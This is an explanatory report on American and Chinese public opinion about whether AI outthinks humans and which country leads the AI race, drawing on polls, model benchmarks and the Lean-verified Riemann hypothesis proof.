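# Public Belief That AI Is Smarter Than Humans, the US–China Race to Lead in AI, and the Ties Between States and AI Companies

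## The terms, the actors and where the technology stands

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human intelligence, such as writing, programming, translating or recognising a face. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength, but they rely on companies to build the leading systems. Those companies earn most of their money from ordinary customers, so debate about which country is ahead soon turns to whom the companies work for.

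The rivalry is commonly called the AI race, a term that describes AI development as a contest between countries, chiefly the United States and China, that one of them can win. The two countries clearly compete, but people who use the term disagree about what would count as winning. Some mean being the first country to build a machine that outdoes people at everything. Others mean being the country whose systems the rest of the world ends up using, or the one whose armed forces adopt AI soonest. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) argues that the United States staked its leadership on having the most capable models and that this strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If Williams is right, a country could come first on every test of ability and still fall behind.

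### Terms for the technology

The core of a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A company adjusts these numbers by training the model on text, images and code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and models lose this label quickly. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second on its Intelligence Index. Three weeks later OpenAI had another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, with the same score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

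Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. There is no agreed test for either, because "nearly all" is imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick has called one current model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Jagged here means excellent at some very hard tasks and poor at others that a competent person finds easy. People can therefore be right about what a particular model can do and still disagree about whether AGI has more or less arrived, depending on whether they give more weight to its strengths or its weaknesses.

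The company behind a closed (or proprietary) model keeps the weights, the model's trained parameters, on its own computers and sells access, so it can watch how customers use the model and cut them off. Anyone, from a student to an army, can download and run an open-weight model without a contract with its maker, and the maker cannot take it back. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. General-purpose AI is an unusually pure case because the same file can serve as both the civilian and the military product. A model that finds software flaws for the owner to repair also finds them for an intruder to exploit.

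### The Chinese actors

The Chinese Communist Party sets the country's direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into national plans and runs the ministries that carry them out. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission, not to the State Council. The PLA's traditional suppliers are large state-owned enterprises. The most important of these for AI is China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radar and other military electronics.

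The firms called private here are those in which the state does not own a controlling share. Several are listed on stock exchanges, and some have state investors. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, builds the Ernie models and operates driverless taxis. Alibaba is an online retailer and cloud-computing company whose Qwen models are open-weight. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a very large games business. iFlytek specialises in speech recognition and machine translation.

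DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, is the newest of these and changed foreign opinion the most when it released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the "DeepSeek moment" but maintain that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But they judge two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, able to do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. GLM comes from Z.ai and Kimi from Moonshot, two younger Beijing companies that now compete at the top of the open-weight field.

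### The American actors

The White House sets AI policy, largely through executive orders. The Pentagon buys AI for the armed forces. Its formal name is the Department of Defense, but the Trump administration also calls it the Department of War. The Commerce Department decides what technology American companies may export and to whom, which gives it control over China's supply of advanced American chips.

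Four American companies appear often in this report. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google, the only one of the four that was already a very large company before the current wave of AI, makes Gemini. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. All four keep their best models closed. Meta and Amazon also build models, and Amazon has recently adopted the open-weight approach.

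### Where the technology stands in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, scores 65 on the Intelligence Index, the highest of the 74 models ranked on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The Index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category of facts and reasoning. About 60% of it depends on questions or answers that the test makers keep private, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on them.

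Which model comes first depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, finance, biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they rate it poorly at software engineering. When Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of its Index in October, no model led all nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led three, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led one, scoring 67% on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. "The leading model" therefore means the one with the highest average on a chosen set of tests, and "the leading country" depends on the same kind of choice.

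The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for tracking ability over time. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 stood at 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's two-day-old Ergo, at 323. Raschka measures the delay from the first day a publicly released closed model reached the same score, which puts Kimi about three months behind the closed frontier. Here too, the result depends on which skill is tested. On computer security, the top open-weight model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a delay roughly twice as long. All these figures cover only released models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept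 to themselves.

Mathematics gives a clearer comparison between AI and the best people in a field than test scores do, because a result is either a proof or not, and some problems have defeated everyone who tried them. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous of these. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits, about as tightly as possible, how far the count of prime numbers below a given size can stray from a simple formula. In August 2026, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett, 2026) reported that Claude could not prove it but had made significant progress on a related problem. A hundred days later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found while working with Claude. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*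 (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

No human referee could read 17 million lines of code, but Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers tested the proof within a day. The formal wording of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people confirmed on their own machines that the code ran without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier lookalike. Several separate programs, in different programming languages, then checked the raw proof, and two of them have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof. The communities concluded that the proof is correct,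 and readers can check this without trusting Anthropic or Claude.

The checks do not show how much of the achievement belongs to the machine. The evidence on that is Alpöge's own account, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran the code independently, called the result "a human triumph" and suggested in the same interview that the most important step may have been "building a machine that can think". The result was not an isolated success. According to Harrison Dupré, OpenAI announced in September that an advanced model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and an argument over credit followed there too.

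The same generation of models does much worse at some everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the six, which included the two that top Epoch's own index of capability, met the standard it expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but other results are consistent with these. In October the best model on a test of real programming jobs produced work that a project's maintainer would accept 46% of the time. On factual questions that GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer correctly, it tended to guess instead of declining to answer, and Artificial Analysis puts its hallucination rate at 59%. A person who could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis could usually also do routine office work with less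 supervision, but AI ability is so far much less even across tasks. This is why the question "is AI smarter than people?" gets such different answers, both in opinion polls and among specialists.

### Three beliefs about AI, nations and companies

Much of the public argument about AI and national power rests on three beliefs, which people often hold together but can hold separately. The first is that AI now thinks as well as people do, or better. The second is that one country must lead in AI, and that it should be one's own. The third is that AI companies act for their states, so that when Baidu or OpenAI releases a model or signs a contract, it does so at least partly on behalf of the Chinese or US government.

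A high opinion of AI's intelligence could lead people to believe that the race matters. If a model can do the work of a first-rate scientist, programmer or military planner, then a country can have as many of these as its computers can run, and the country in second place may seem outnumbered. This reasoning also assumes that a lead lasts long enough to be useful. A three-month lead helps little if the follower closes the gap every time. It could help a great deal if the leader's AI speeds up the building of the next AI, since the gap would then grow.

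Belief in the race could in turn change how people see the companies. A government that thinks its safety depends on winning has reason to fund its AI firms, favour them over foreign rivals, and perhaps give them orders. The firms have reason to present themselves as national champions, because doing so brings contracts and may keep regulators away. Officials in the rival country see this and conclude that the firms are in effect part of the state. Americans usually cite military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors so that each can use the other's technology, money and people. Chinese critics can point to the Pentagon's contracts with American AI companies. This conclusion also rests on an unstated premise that either the government can make a company do what it wants or the company already wants the same thing.

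The influence can also run the other way. An official who regards every Chinese model as an act of the Chinese state will take a good release from Moonshot as a sign that China is gaining, while a customer might see only a cheaper product. A company seeking public money benefits from insisting both that its models are brilliant and that foreign competitors are close behind.

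## Whether people think AI is smarter than humans

Americans are almost evenly divided on whether AI already thinks better than people do, and their answers depend heavily on whom they are asked to compare it with. The most detailed evidence comes from an online YouGov survey of 1,110 adult US citizens on 16–20 July 2026. When YouGov asked how AI's thinking compares with the average person's, 33% said AI's is better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. YouGov then repeated the comparison for several kinds of people, for a list of public figures, and for "you". The table gives the percentage who said AI thinks better minus the percentage who said it thinks worse.

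| AI compared with | Lead of "better" over "worse", in points |
|---|---|
| The average toddler | +45 |
| The average elementary school student | +40 |
| Joe Biden | +34 |
| Donald Trump | +33 |
| The average high school student | +27 |
| JD Vance | +24 |
| Kamala Harris | +23 |
| Republicans | +15 |
| Democrats | +13 |
| Barack Obama | +10 |
| The average person | +4 |
| The average computer programmer | +2 |
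| The average college professor | +1 |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, astrophysicist | −4 |

Tyson was the only individual on the list whom more people rated above AI as a thinker than below it. More people rated AI above Ken Jennings, famous for winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, than below him, and more rated it above themselves than below.

The leads in the table for the average person, the programmer, the professor and Tyson are small enough to be compatible with a tie. YouGov's margin of error of about 4 points applies to a single percentage. The margin for the gap between two answers to the same question is wider, about 6 points here, because a respondent who switches from "worse" to "better" changes both percentages at once.

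The larger leads can't all be judgements of how well AI thinks. Taken literally, they would mean that Trump and Biden think less well than the average high school student. They would also mean that AI thinks clearly better than both Democrats and Republicans but barely better than the average person, although most Americans side with one party or the other. YouGov attributes this to partisanship. Democrats are much more likely to place AI above Republicans than above Democrats, Republicans do the opposite, and both groups mark their opponents down by more than they mark themselves up. Saying that AI thinks better than Donald Trump is therefore partly a way of expressing dislike of him.

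The answers also vary with the kind of task. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI is better than humans and 18% said it is worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said it is better and 28% said it is worse, and on creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. People who use AI a lot rated it more highly on all three than people who rarely or never use it.

### What "think better" measures

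About seven weeks before the July poll, a similar question produced a very different result. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens whether AI is "currently able to think and reason better or worse than humans". 17% said better, 21% said about the same, 43% said worse and 19% did not know. Taken at face value, the two polls show a 26-point lead for "worse" at the start of June becoming a 4-point lead for "better" by the middle of July.

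Opinion about AI does not usually change that fast. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares answers from 2023 and 2026 about particular tasks, such as driving a car and giving medical advice. The largest change in three years was a seven-point fall in the share who think AI drives worse than people do. Most of the difference between the two YouGov results therefore probably comes from the wording. "Humans" can make people think of Einstein as well as a neighbour, while "the average person" sets a lower standard. The July questions about types of task did compare AI with humans in general, but they were about answering questions, which anyone can watch a chatbot do. The earlier question neither specified the average person nor concerned a task that people can easily watch AI do. An experiment that gave each wording to half of the same sample would show how much the wording matters.

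*Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026), an analysis for RealClearPolitics, misreported the main figure from the earlier poll. It said that 43% had concluded that AI cannot reason better than humans, but 43% is the share who said that AI reasons worse. The share who said that AI does not reason better is 64%, which includes those who called the two about equal.

Some of those who answered "worse" may have been considering whether AI has inner experience rather than how well it performs. In the same poll, 83% agreed with a statement from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV that AI feels neither joy nor pain and does not know from within what love or work mean. Someone who believes that real thought requires such experience could say that a chatbot thinks worse than most people while accepting that it gives better answers.

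Some people consider AI smarter than themselves without believing that it thinks. *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 American chatbot users by researchers at Elon University. In the survey, 49% considered the models they use smarter than themselves, including 26% who said "a lot smarter". Only 39% said that their main model shows a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time. Therefore, at least one in ten considered the models smarter than themselves but did not say that their main model shows this capacity even some of the time.

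YouGov (2026) reported that in the earlier poll, 48% of adults under 45 considered AI's reasoning equal to or better than that of humans, compared with 31% of older adults. Republicans split almost evenly between "worse" (43%) and "the same or better" (42%), while Democrats and independents leaned towards "worse". Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect benefits from it, so in the United States a high opinion of AI's intelligence tends to go with a favourable view of the technology.

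The July question had not been asked before with the same wording, so it cannot show a trend. YouGov has repeated a question about machine intelligence twice a year since January 2021, but Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) shows how awkward its wording is. Respondents choose between statements, one of which is that "most robots" have already become more intelligent than humans. People who are impressed by ChatGPT but not by physical robots have no good option. Gallup's series is more useful because it covers specific tasks. Americans still rate AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, but fewer do so than before on driving, financial advice and medical advice. Those who changed their minds mostly moved to "about as well as people".

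### How these opinions compare with what AI could do

Some of the disagreement reflects how uneven AI's abilities are. The public rates AI highest on factual knowledge. The leading models of 2026 hold far more facts than any person, but a user who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference has good reason to rate it lower. The public is more doubtful about complex reasoning, where AI made its most striking advances of the year, but YouGov asked its question four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

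An older poll shows how quickly such judgements can become outdated. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,122 adult citizens to compare AI with people who do various jobs professionally. Translation was the only job at which clearly more respondents rated AI better (42%) than worse (22%). Opinion on software was almost evenly split, with 29% rating AI better and 27% worse. More respondents rated AI worse than better at scientific research (39% to 24%), diagnosing illness (43% to 20%), driving (54% to 16%) and therapy (58% to 11%). Only 34% expected AI to be better than professional scientists at research in ten years' time. The Riemann proof followed fifteen months after the poll. Mathematics is only one part of science, and Claude worked with a professional mathematician, but few respondents can have expected such a result so soon.

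The public's near tie between AI and the average programmer is easier to defend, because the best models still often fail at real programming jobs. In July, 29% said that AI thinks worse than the average person. That view is harder to defend if thinking means getting hard questions right, since the average person cannot write a working program or follow a university mathematics paper. It is much easier to defend if thinking also includes finishing an ordinary job or knowing when to say "I don't know".

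### What is known about opinion in China

No published national poll in China appears to ask whether AI already thinks better than people. The nearest substitute is an April 2024 survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two most prestigious universities. It took place nine months before DeepSeek released R1, so its results are dated. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, collected 1,028 valid responses, divided almost equally between the two universities. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan (up to about $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat, which also helped keep out bots and repeat answers.

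The students were asked how likely it is that AI "will one day be more intelligent than humans". Half agreed that it will, about 33% disagreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. The question gave no date, and the answers don't show how the students rated the AI of 2024. Students at Tsinghua, the more scientific of the two universities, were more sceptical, although they also reported knowing more about AI.

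Corvino and Li compare this with a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which estimated that 67% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI will become more intelligent than people. The gap may reflect a real difference, but the surveys are only loosely comparable because the American one was about a year older, covered adults of all kinds, and counted "moderately likely" as a yes. Another Chinese survey suggests the opposite. The Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", which covers both AGI and superintelligence, and 76% thought it could be achieved.

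The student survey has other limits. Students at two elite universities in Beijing do not represent the whole country, and people in an authoritarian state may give the answer they think is safe, especially when they have handed over their WeChat IDs to get paid. This concern applies most to the political questions. About 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The Chinese government favours both positions, but it has no obvious preferred answer on whether machines will surpass human intelligence.

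Two other Chinese studies address related questions. *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* (roughly, "Chinese citizens' understanding of AI and attitudes to it"), by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), draws on the fourteenth national survey of scientific literacy, a natural place for a question about machine intelligence. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares China with Germany, does cover AI surpassing human intelligence, but it asked people how risky this would be. The Chinese respondents rated it fairly risky, about as risky as AI supervising private life. People can consider something risky without expecting it, so these ratings are poor evidence of what they believe will happen.

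### Optimism about AI is a different belief

Most of what people cite as Chinese confidence in AI concerns its usefulness. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports a survey by the communications firm Edelman in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, against 17% in the United States. An article in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2025 study by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG, in which 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work, against 52% of Americans, and 88% said they use AI intentionally, against 48%. The article also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans.

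None of these questions mentions intelligence, and people can trust or welcome a machine without thinking it intelligent. In the student survey, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, but only 50% expected it ever to be more intelligent than humans. American views are close to the reverse. In Gallup's 2026 survey, just 9% said AI does more good than harm and 39% said it does more harm than good, while a growing share rated its work as equal to a person's. Chinese enthusiasm for AI therefore does not prove that the Chinese public believes in superhuman machines.

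The enthusiasm may come partly from fear. The Asterisk article traces it to the 1990s, when the Chinese government let large parts of state industry shrink or close. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs, many in the industrial north-east, where employers had also provided housing, medical care and schools. Officials described the change as inevitable. Other people were getting rich meanwhile, so neighbours often blamed those who failed to recover for not trying hard enough, and sometimes they blamed themselves. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, a fear that whoever misses the current opportunity will never get another.

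On this account, the "last bus" was once learning English, then learning to code, and is now AI. More than 250,000 people paid for elementary AI courses in 2023. In 2026, crowds queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite repeated government warnings about its security. A person in that queue might tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks because they are excited about it or because they see no choice, and the usual survey questions do not distinguish between these reasons.

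This is a fair criticism of the polls, but it doesn't show how many people are afraid. The article relies on history and anecdote, and it acknowledges that many Chinese respondents are sincerely enthusiastic because they have seen technology improve their lives within a generation. Hope and worry can also grow together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and that anxiety rose too. A better survey would ask people whether they would still want to use AI if nobody around them did, since those motivated mainly by fear of falling behind should say no.

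### AlphaGo and China's "Sputnik moment"

Popular histories of Chinese AI policy often begin with the victories of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, at Go, a board game that originated in China. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later the State Council published its national AI plan. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. The phrase refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which alarmed Americans and led Congress to spend much more on space and scientific education. According to Kai-Fu Lee, more than 280 million people in China watched the games against Lee Sedol.

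Kai-Fu Lee invests in Chinese AI companies, which benefit from a story of national awakening. But people closer to the government said something similar. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that professors who had advised Beijing on AI thought the 2016 match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese military thinkers saw AlphaGo's success as a sign of how AI could help with command decisions in war.

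China's AI effort began before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. The State Council had listed AI among its priorities in its "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015, and Baidu's chief executive had proposed a national "China Brain" project earlier that year. The government released a three-year plan for AI two months after the match, so officials had probably begun work on it beforehand. Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have prompted the national plan of July 2017, although it may have helped to publicise it. AlphaGo's influence is also hard to separate from that of the AI policy reports the White House published in October 2016.

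The episode is even weaker evidence that public feeling moved the government. According to press reports at the time, the Chinese authorities stopped websites and broadcasters from showing the Ke Jie match live. If the professors were right, the opinions that mattered were those of a fairly small number of politicians, and AlphaGo gave them a reason to spend more, and sooner, on something they already wanted. Sputnik had a similar effect in the United States, which had announced its own satellite programme in 1955, two years before the Soviet launch.

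## Which country people think is ahead, and whether they want to lead

In June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, three times the 12% who thought the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. These figures are from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which reports a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June.

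In every group for which Pew published figures, more people said China was ahead in AI than said the United States was. Republicans and people who lean Republican chose China over the United States by 30% to 17%, and Democrats and people who lean Democratic did so by 43% to 9%. Men were more than twice as likely as women to choose the United States (18% to 7%), but 31% of men chose China. People who use AI chatbots were more likely than people who don't to choose the United States and less likely to be unsure, but 36% of both groups chose China.

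Pew published these results on 23 July. President Trump said "We're leading China" the same day, Seth and Quaggin reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. Only about one in six Republicans had told Pew a month earlier that the US was ahead of China.

### Why another poll found the opposite

A week before Pew began its interviews, the London consultancy Public First polled Americans and got almost the opposite result. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that 51% put the United States ahead and 24% put China ahead. *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* (Wilkins) adds that the other 25% said they did not know. The three figures add up to 100%, so Public First apparently did not offer "about equal" as an answer.

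| Americans' answers, 2026 | Pew | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| United States ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China ahead | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | apparently not offered |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |
| US share among those who named one country | 25% | 68% |

The two polls are still far apart in the bottom row, which leaves out everyone who did not name a leader, so the "not sure" answer can't explain the difference. Both polls also allowed that answer, and the shares who chose it differ by only 8 points.

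Public First's lack of an "about equal" answer does not explain the conflict either. Even if all 18% who gave that answer to Pew had chosen the United States instead, the American total would have been 30%, still below China's 36%. China's share is even harder to explain, because removing one answer should push people towards those that remain, yet the share choosing China was 12 points lower in Public First's poll than in Pew's.

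The samples differ too. Pew uses a standing panel recruited by mail from randomly chosen home addresses. Public First usually polls anonymously online and weights the results, as Bezalel (2026) says it did for another survey this year in *New polling for Tools for Humanity*. An online sample like this may include too many heavy AI users. But chatbot users in Pew's data also chose China, by 36% to 16%, so oversampling them would not turn a Chinese lead into a large American one.

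The remaining possible explanations are the question's wording and whatever came before it. Pew asked which country is more advanced "when it comes to developing artificial intelligence", while news accounts describe the Public First question as one about capability and innovation. Public First also asked people which countries' models they trust. If that came first, respondents may have been thinking of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are all American, when they answered the question about who leads. This is a guess, but either firm could easily test it by including the other's question, word for word, in its next survey.

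The difference may come from how Public First asks the question rather than from a temporary shift in opinion. The firm's 2025 slides, *What does the public think about AI?*, reported that just over a quarter of Americans believed China had already taken the lead, which is close to its 24% in 2026. Public First seems to get a low figure for China whenever it asks Americans, and someone who had seen only its polls would think American opinion was settled and fairly confident. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of research on attitudes to AI, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when. The gap between the two polls is an unusually large example. Neither 36% nor 24% is a very reliable estimate of the share of Americans who think China is winning, and the 12% and the 51% are even less reliable.

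### What people in other countries think

Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, and China came first in 11 of them. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that only Americans, Japanese, Indians and Vietnamese put the United States first. The other countries polled were Canada, France, Germany, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa (GZERO Media, 2026).

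News accounts disagree about how many people think China is ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that "a clear majority" chose China in each of the 11 countries, but Wilkins's national figures contradict this. China led by 40% to 27% in Canada and by about the same in France, by 44% to 26% in the United Kingdom, and by 49% to 36% in Mexico. In each of these countries, China was the most common answer, but less than half of people chose it. The confusion may come from leaving out the undecided. Among Britons who named one of the two countries, 63% named China, but this excludes the roughly 30% of Britons who were least sure that anybody is ahead.

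Thinking that a country makes the most capable AI is different from trusting its models. Public First calculated "net trust" in each country's models by subtracting the percentage of people who distrust them from the percentage who trust them. Japan came first at +22 and the United States second at +16, while China came tenth at −8. According to The Next Web, people trusted models from their own country most, and China attracted both strong trust and strong distrust, so its net score can hide large groups on both sides. Most of the people who said they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

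Pew has also asked whether people trust China, the United States or the European Union to regulate AI. Its 2025 survey covered 25 countries and interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants. Pew expanded the survey to 37 countries in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents the results. In the larger survey, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trust China more than the United States, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). China's standing could look better in 2026 simply because Pew added places where China is more trusted, so a comparison over time must use only the countries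 in both surveys.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers measure the distance between American and Chinese models in points or in time. The gap in points is the difference between the best American and best Chinese scores on the same test on the same day. The delay is the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it.

Suppose an American model first scores 60 on a test in March, a Chinese model scores 60 in September, and by then the best American model has reached 70. The delay is six months and the gap is ten points. The two measures can move in different directions. If both countries speed up, the same six-month delay will mean a larger gap. If a test is nearly solved, with the American model at 96% and the Chinese one at 93%, the gap shrinks to three points, however long the delay.

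Reports of a tiny gap and reports of a delay of several months can therefore both be correct. The Next Web cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, published in April, for a gap of "a few percentage points" on hard tests. According to Digital Today, a South Korean technology site, the Index also found that American and Chinese models were taking turns in the top positions, whereas earlier editions showed a clear American lead. By December, American models held the top places on the main combined index, and the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in Raschka's comparison.

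That comparison is between open-weight and closed models, not between China and the United States. The national gap could be smaller if a Chinese company has a closed model that outperforms the best open one, or larger if there are stronger American models that haven't been released.

A single ranking can also support different views of which country is ahead. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came eighth and Zhipu's (now Z.ai's) GLM-5.1 came ninth on Code Arena, which ranks models at building the visible part of websites. The other eight models in the top ten were all Anthropic's, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. The United States was clearly ahead on that list because of one company, but two of the three companies in the top ten were Chinese, and neither OpenAI nor Google appeared.

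The 12% of Americans who told Pew that the United States is ahead were therefore right about the ability of released models, and so was Trump. His claim in June that the country was ahead "by a lot", which Dahlkamp quotes, is much harder to support from a lead of a few months. The 18% who called the countries about equal were not far wrong. The 36% who chose China were mistaken if they meant the best models. But Pew asked about "developing" AI, which covers more than models. According to Digital Today, the AI Index has China ahead in patents, research papers and the development of autonomous robots, and the United States ahead in capital, infrastructure and chips. Someone who thinks of AI mainly as factory robots could reasonably choose China.

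### What DeepSeek changed

People usually date the idea that China might be winning to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first well-known reasoning model, four months earlier. R1 scored about as well as o1 on several math and programming tests.

Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at that time the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million, and some investors concluded that good AI would soon need far fewer chips. That figure covered only the computing for the final training run. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report that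 it excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news stories didn't mention this. American technology companies went on to spend more on data centres that year than the year before.

R1 changed less than the headlines suggested. It did not put China ahead, because it matched something an American company already had. It showed that a Chinese laboratory could copy a new kind of model within months, despite American limits on chip exports, and was willing to give the result away. Other Chinese companies then released their own open-weight models. The good reputation of Chinese models in 2026 comes more from those later releases than from R1, which few businesses used for serious work.

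R1's effect on public opinion is harder to establish than most accounts suggest, because neither Pew nor Public First has a comparable result from before R1 came out in January 2025. Public First asked in both 2025 and 2026, and the share of Americans choosing China hardly changed. Opinion may have shifted in other countries. In 2025 the firm described them as split over who was ahead, and a year later China came first in 11 of 15 countries. If opinion did shift, it did so well after the week Nvidia's shares fell, and a steady supply of cheap Chinese models that people could try for themselves explains it better than a single release. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, cost roughly a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans.

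### Whether Americans want to lead

Pew also asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 43% called it extremely important (22%) or very important (21%). Answers differed more by age than by party.

| | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
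| Aged 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Aged 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead and much less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important. Women differed from men in the same way. Among women, 41% put China ahead and 36% thought it extremely or very important to lead, compared with 31% and 50% of men. These are group averages, so the women who put China ahead may not be the ones who care less about leading. But the figures don't support the idea that Americans want to lead because they are alarmed about China. National pride would fit better, since it could make people both more likely to say that America is ahead and more anxious for it to stay there.

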